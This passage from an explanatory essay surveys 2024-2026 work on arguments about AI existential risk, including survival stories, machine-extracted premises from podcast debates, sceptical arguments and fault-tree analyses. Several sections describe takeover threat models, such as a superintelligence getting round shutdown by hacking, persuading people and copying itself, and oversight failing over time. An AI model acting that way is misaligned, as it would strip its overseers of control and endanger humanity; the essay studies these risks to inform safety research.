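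If Carlsmith reduced premise 3 from 40 to 25 percent because the best models behaved well in tests, the product of his estimates would fall from 9.9 to 6.2 percent. If he instead raised premises 3 and 5 to 50 percent each because of the break-ins, it would rise to 15 percent. Reasonable people could make either change after reading the same studies, and they would now disagree mainly about how well alignment and human responses will hold up as AI systems become more capable.

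## Other ways of setting out the argument, 2024 to 2026

All these revisions keep Carlsmith's six premises and change only the numbers. Between 2024 and 2026, other authors changed the form of the argument, and some raised questions that the six premises leave out.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so they classify the ways of surviving by which premise fails.

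| Survival story | Premise that fails | Why humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | First | Extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build |
| Cultural plateau | First | Humanity bans the research |
| Alignment | Second | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | Second | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems |

If readers object that Carlsmith's path to catastrophe is speculative, Cappelen and colleagues want them to describe a path to survival as well, since that path may be just as speculative.

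They consider the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070. Their idea of destruction covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free, which Carlsmith would count as permanent disempowerment.

A technical plateau could happen if language models ran out of human-written data, or if making them larger never taught them to plan. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia. Even if superintelligence were impossible, millions of AIs with roughly human abilities might be dangerous. To keep humanity safe, the plateau would also have to come before terrorists could use AI to destroy humanity.

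A cultural plateau needs a ban that lasts thousands of years. Governments would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Accidents might persuade them, but only if large, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fixable fault. The break-ins of 2026 did poorly on the last condition because Anthropic could trace part of its trouble to a setup mistake. Cappelen and colleagues cite the end of airship development after the Hindenburg disaster as a precedent, but admit that none of their precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

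Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise about a ban, so someone who expects one has to lower the probability of the premise about incentives to build AI, or of the later premises about deployment and correction. Treating a ban separately also shows that one safeguard can undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to stop development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't suggest causing accidents, but they want people to be ready to use one to bring about a ban. They also acknowledge that preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

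Alignment requires only that AI systems have no interest in destroying people, not that they be good. They might care only about mathematics, or leave Earth. But companies will train AI workers to help them beat other companies, and AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources and for control. If a system left Earth harmlessly, its developers would try to build a useful one that stayed. Svarc objected in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not end in destruction, as relations between countries show. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, and that people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

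Oversight has to be almost perfect for a very long time. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and safeguards may lag behind new abilities for a while. Successful oversight could also encourage developers to build something more powerful.

The long time frame accounts for much of this difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing catastrophically each year. The chance of a catastrophe is about 5 percent within 49 years, the time from Carlsmith's report to 2070, but 86 percent within 2,000 years. If the annual risk instead halves every century, the chance over 2,000 years is only about 18 percent. The case against oversight therefore depends on whether safety keeps improving. Cappelen and colleagues expect periods of danger to recur whenever AI gains new abilities.

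#### The arithmetic of survival

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. One of their examples is a person who is most hopeful about alignment. She gives the technical plateau a 10 percent chance, the cultural plateau 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent. Her chance of destruction is

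0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 percent.

Giving every story a 10 percent chance results in a 66 percent chance of destruction, while giving every story a 90 percent chance results in 0.01 percent. A ninefold difference on each story therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5 percent and that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident, though they don't choose one set of figures. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance, for example, must give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent to bring the risk down to 5 percent. But giving each of the four stories only 53 percent is enough to bring it below 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues describe difficulties that may justify figures lower than 53 percent, but they don't derive any figures from those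 difficulties.

Treating doom as the default also doesn't remove the bias that worried Soares, because each extra survival story lowers the estimated chance of doom. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance would halve it.

Dung proposed such a fifth story in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Many superhuman AIs might exist, some or all of them misaligned, but each might be unable to take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, he argued, no human has yet destroyed humanity because one person lacks the power and large groups are hard to organise. Adding a category for "everything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

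Dung concluded that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because they leave out ways to survive. He recommended using them alongside arguments like Carlsmith's, which give a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

This check is useful only if both estimates concern the same outcome. A permanent but fairly benign AI government could count towards Carlsmith's total but not towards Cappelen and colleagues' total. His lower bound could then exceed their upper bound without anyone having made a mistake.

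In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted the fifth story and, in principle, the point about bounds, but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. Someone wondering whether a friend will come to a party can list the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and the list will usually include the real one. But such lists are reliable because people have seen many friends miss parties, and they have no comparable experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

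They also gave a simple reason to think that several powerful AIs might be safer than one. If each AI has an even chance of being aligned, humanity has an even chance of survival with only one. With many, about half will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about half the resources. The advantage may disappear if the AIs fight, or if making a system safe also makes it weaker.

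The survival stories give little detail about how a catastrophe would unfold. Alignment and oversight cover most of what Carlsmith split into premises 3, 4 and 5, so two people who disagree about oversight may not learn whether their dispute is about detecting dangerous systems or about stopping them. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, raised the possibility that competition with AI could leave people alive but permanently badly off. Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their definition of destruction doesn't include this.

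### Premises extracted by machine

Most people who argue about AI risk never write out their premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and later revised, uses language models to write out the premises of AI risk arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. It covers 491 of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

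Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then identified the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including unstated ones that the argument needed. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

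The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76 percent of which relied on at least one unstated premise. The median chain had five premises, one fewer than Carlsmith's. Guests stated more than 90 percent of their facts and forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims and about 40 percent of their definitions and value judgements. Garfinkel's complaint about vague concepts seems to apply to the wider debate too, since definitions are among the premises that guests most often omit.

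To check the extraction, two doctoral students themselves identified the arguments in 30 of the summaries and then examined the models' versions. In the first round, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. After the researchers improved the system, the students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries and found no invented content.

This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary, but it doesn't show whether the summaries, which models also wrote, match the interviews. The researchers also didn't ask any guests whether they accepted the unstated premises attributed to them.

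The number of unstated premises an analyst finds also depends on how complete the argument has to be. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a model to reconstruct 3,175 arguments on general subjects, and software to check whether the conclusions followed. On average, about 41 percent of the premises in an argument were unstated. But an analyst can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which doesn't explain why the conclusion follows. Ryu and colleagues allow this for arguments not meant as strict proofs.

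#### An optimist and a pessimist

Koçak and colleagues' comparisons include one between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence in the long run. The two appeared in separate episodes.

In the reconstruction, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards to systems as clever as a cat before they build cleverer ones. He compares this to the decades engineers spent refining jet engines. He also argues that if some systems go rogue, good ones can fight them, and that people have historically found countermeasures to new technology.

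Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself, and that nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. The models added one premise he hadn't stated, that no complex software has ever remained free of bugs indefinitely.

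The models found seven disagreements and classified three of them as roots, meaning that they don't depend on the others:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems can make catastrophic failures recoverable;
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance.

The other four all follow from the first. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so values are not the problem.

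The first root is close to Garfinkel's old question about gradual progress, which Carlsmith includes in his estimate for premise 5 and not as a separate premise. The second and third roots overlap, because in both LeCun disputes Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance. If that claim is false, both disagreements largely disappear.

The comparison also leaves out how likely each man thinks catastrophe is. LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks, while Yampolskiy concludes, in part, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both could be right on that point, because a risk can be manageable without being zero. A probability and a date from each man, which Carlsmith gave for every premise, would show how much they actually disagree.

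Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. On average, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about facts and 11 percent about value judgements. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 also traced the disagreement mainly to different expectations about the future. But the conclusions came from podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts, and the researchers didn't judge whether anyone's premises were true.

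### The sceptics' arguments in numbered premises

Garfinkel had asked sceptics as well as believers to write down their reasons. By 2025, sceptics had given many reasons in newspapers and interviews but few in academic papers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues rewrote three popular sceptical arguments as premises and found all three inadequate.

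The first argument is that talk about existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does. Its main premise lists four effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians doing the same with legislation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk about existential risk had caused any of these. They thought ChatGPT better explained the investment. In California, the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accepted that there may be some trade-offs. Even if the argument succeeded, it would be about where attention should go and wouldn't make any of Carlsmith's premises less likely.

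The second argument appeals to human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor judgement. In simplified form, it runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if people fail in some way.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. If people can reduce the risk this way, and have other good reasons to, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

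The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues question premise 1 with a case in which researchers each act sensibly but their discoveries combine into something dangerous. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological disaster would involve one and the premise would be uninformative. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter.

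The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse it access to weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints by hacking, persuading people and copying itself. They find the decision not to build it more promising, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023. (Uuk works there.)

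The conclusion of this argument is that people are able to prevent a catastrophe, but sceptics need the stronger conclusion that they probably will. People could have many chances to prevent one and still miss them all. The reply from Swoboda and colleagues is also incomplete, because it assumes a superintelligence. Carlsmith set a lower bar for APS systems, and people might well be able to switch off a system that only just met it.

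Swoboda and colleagues say that their versions of the arguments are plausible reconstructions and may not match what any particular critic believes. They chose the three arguments for their popularity, and Thorstad's and Gallow's objections to instrumental convergence are not among them. Refuting popular arguments against a conclusion also doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

### Failure modes and audits

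The most recent proposals start from engineering practice. Much like a fault tree, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the separate ways disaster could come about and the barriers that might stop it. It distinguishes three outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and four starting points (misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy too soon).

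In a typical path, serious harm occurs and spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and some may adapt.

In the analysis, disempowerment follows a different path. People hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose their influence, and eventually have no realistic way to get it back. No sudden disaster has to occur. This path fits Carlsmith's argument badly, because it need not involve the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. The analysis also treats recovery as a separate step, whereas Carlsmith includes it in the word "permanently" in premise 5. Someone who thinks that people would eventually rebuild or regain control can say so without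 disputing the initial disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki also write the danger as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where the first term is what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second is people's capacity to monitor and restrain them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only shorthand. They give no probability of extinction either. A reader can see where a barrier might fail but not whether a path has a one in ten or a one in a million chance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* identifies this as a common weakness of work on catastrophic AI risk. Such work usually conveys uncertainty through stories and scenarios, which makes it hard to set limits on risk or decide which safeguards should come first.

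Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for evidence in research that makes claims about AI safety, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could use. A high score would mean that outsiders could inspect and challenge the evidence, not that a system is safe. Navaie argues that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a false claim could cause. A 99.9 percent success rate may be excellent for an ordinary product but inadequate where one failure could be irreversible.

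In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed the limits of their findings and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers and one scorer, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. A separate audit found that papers hardly ever quantified the remaining risk.

An audit of this kind would help readers of Carlsmith's table, who can't tell from the six credences whether a figure relies on ten independent experiments or on one developer's account of its own model. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from developers describing their own models. But the audit covers one claim at a time and has no rule for combining claims into an overall risk. It is also deliberately one-sided, because Navaie wants reviewers to examine every safety claim as though it were false.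 That makes sense for deciding whether to release a system, but someone estimating premise 3 needs to examine claims of danger just as closely, because a failure to prove that a system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous.
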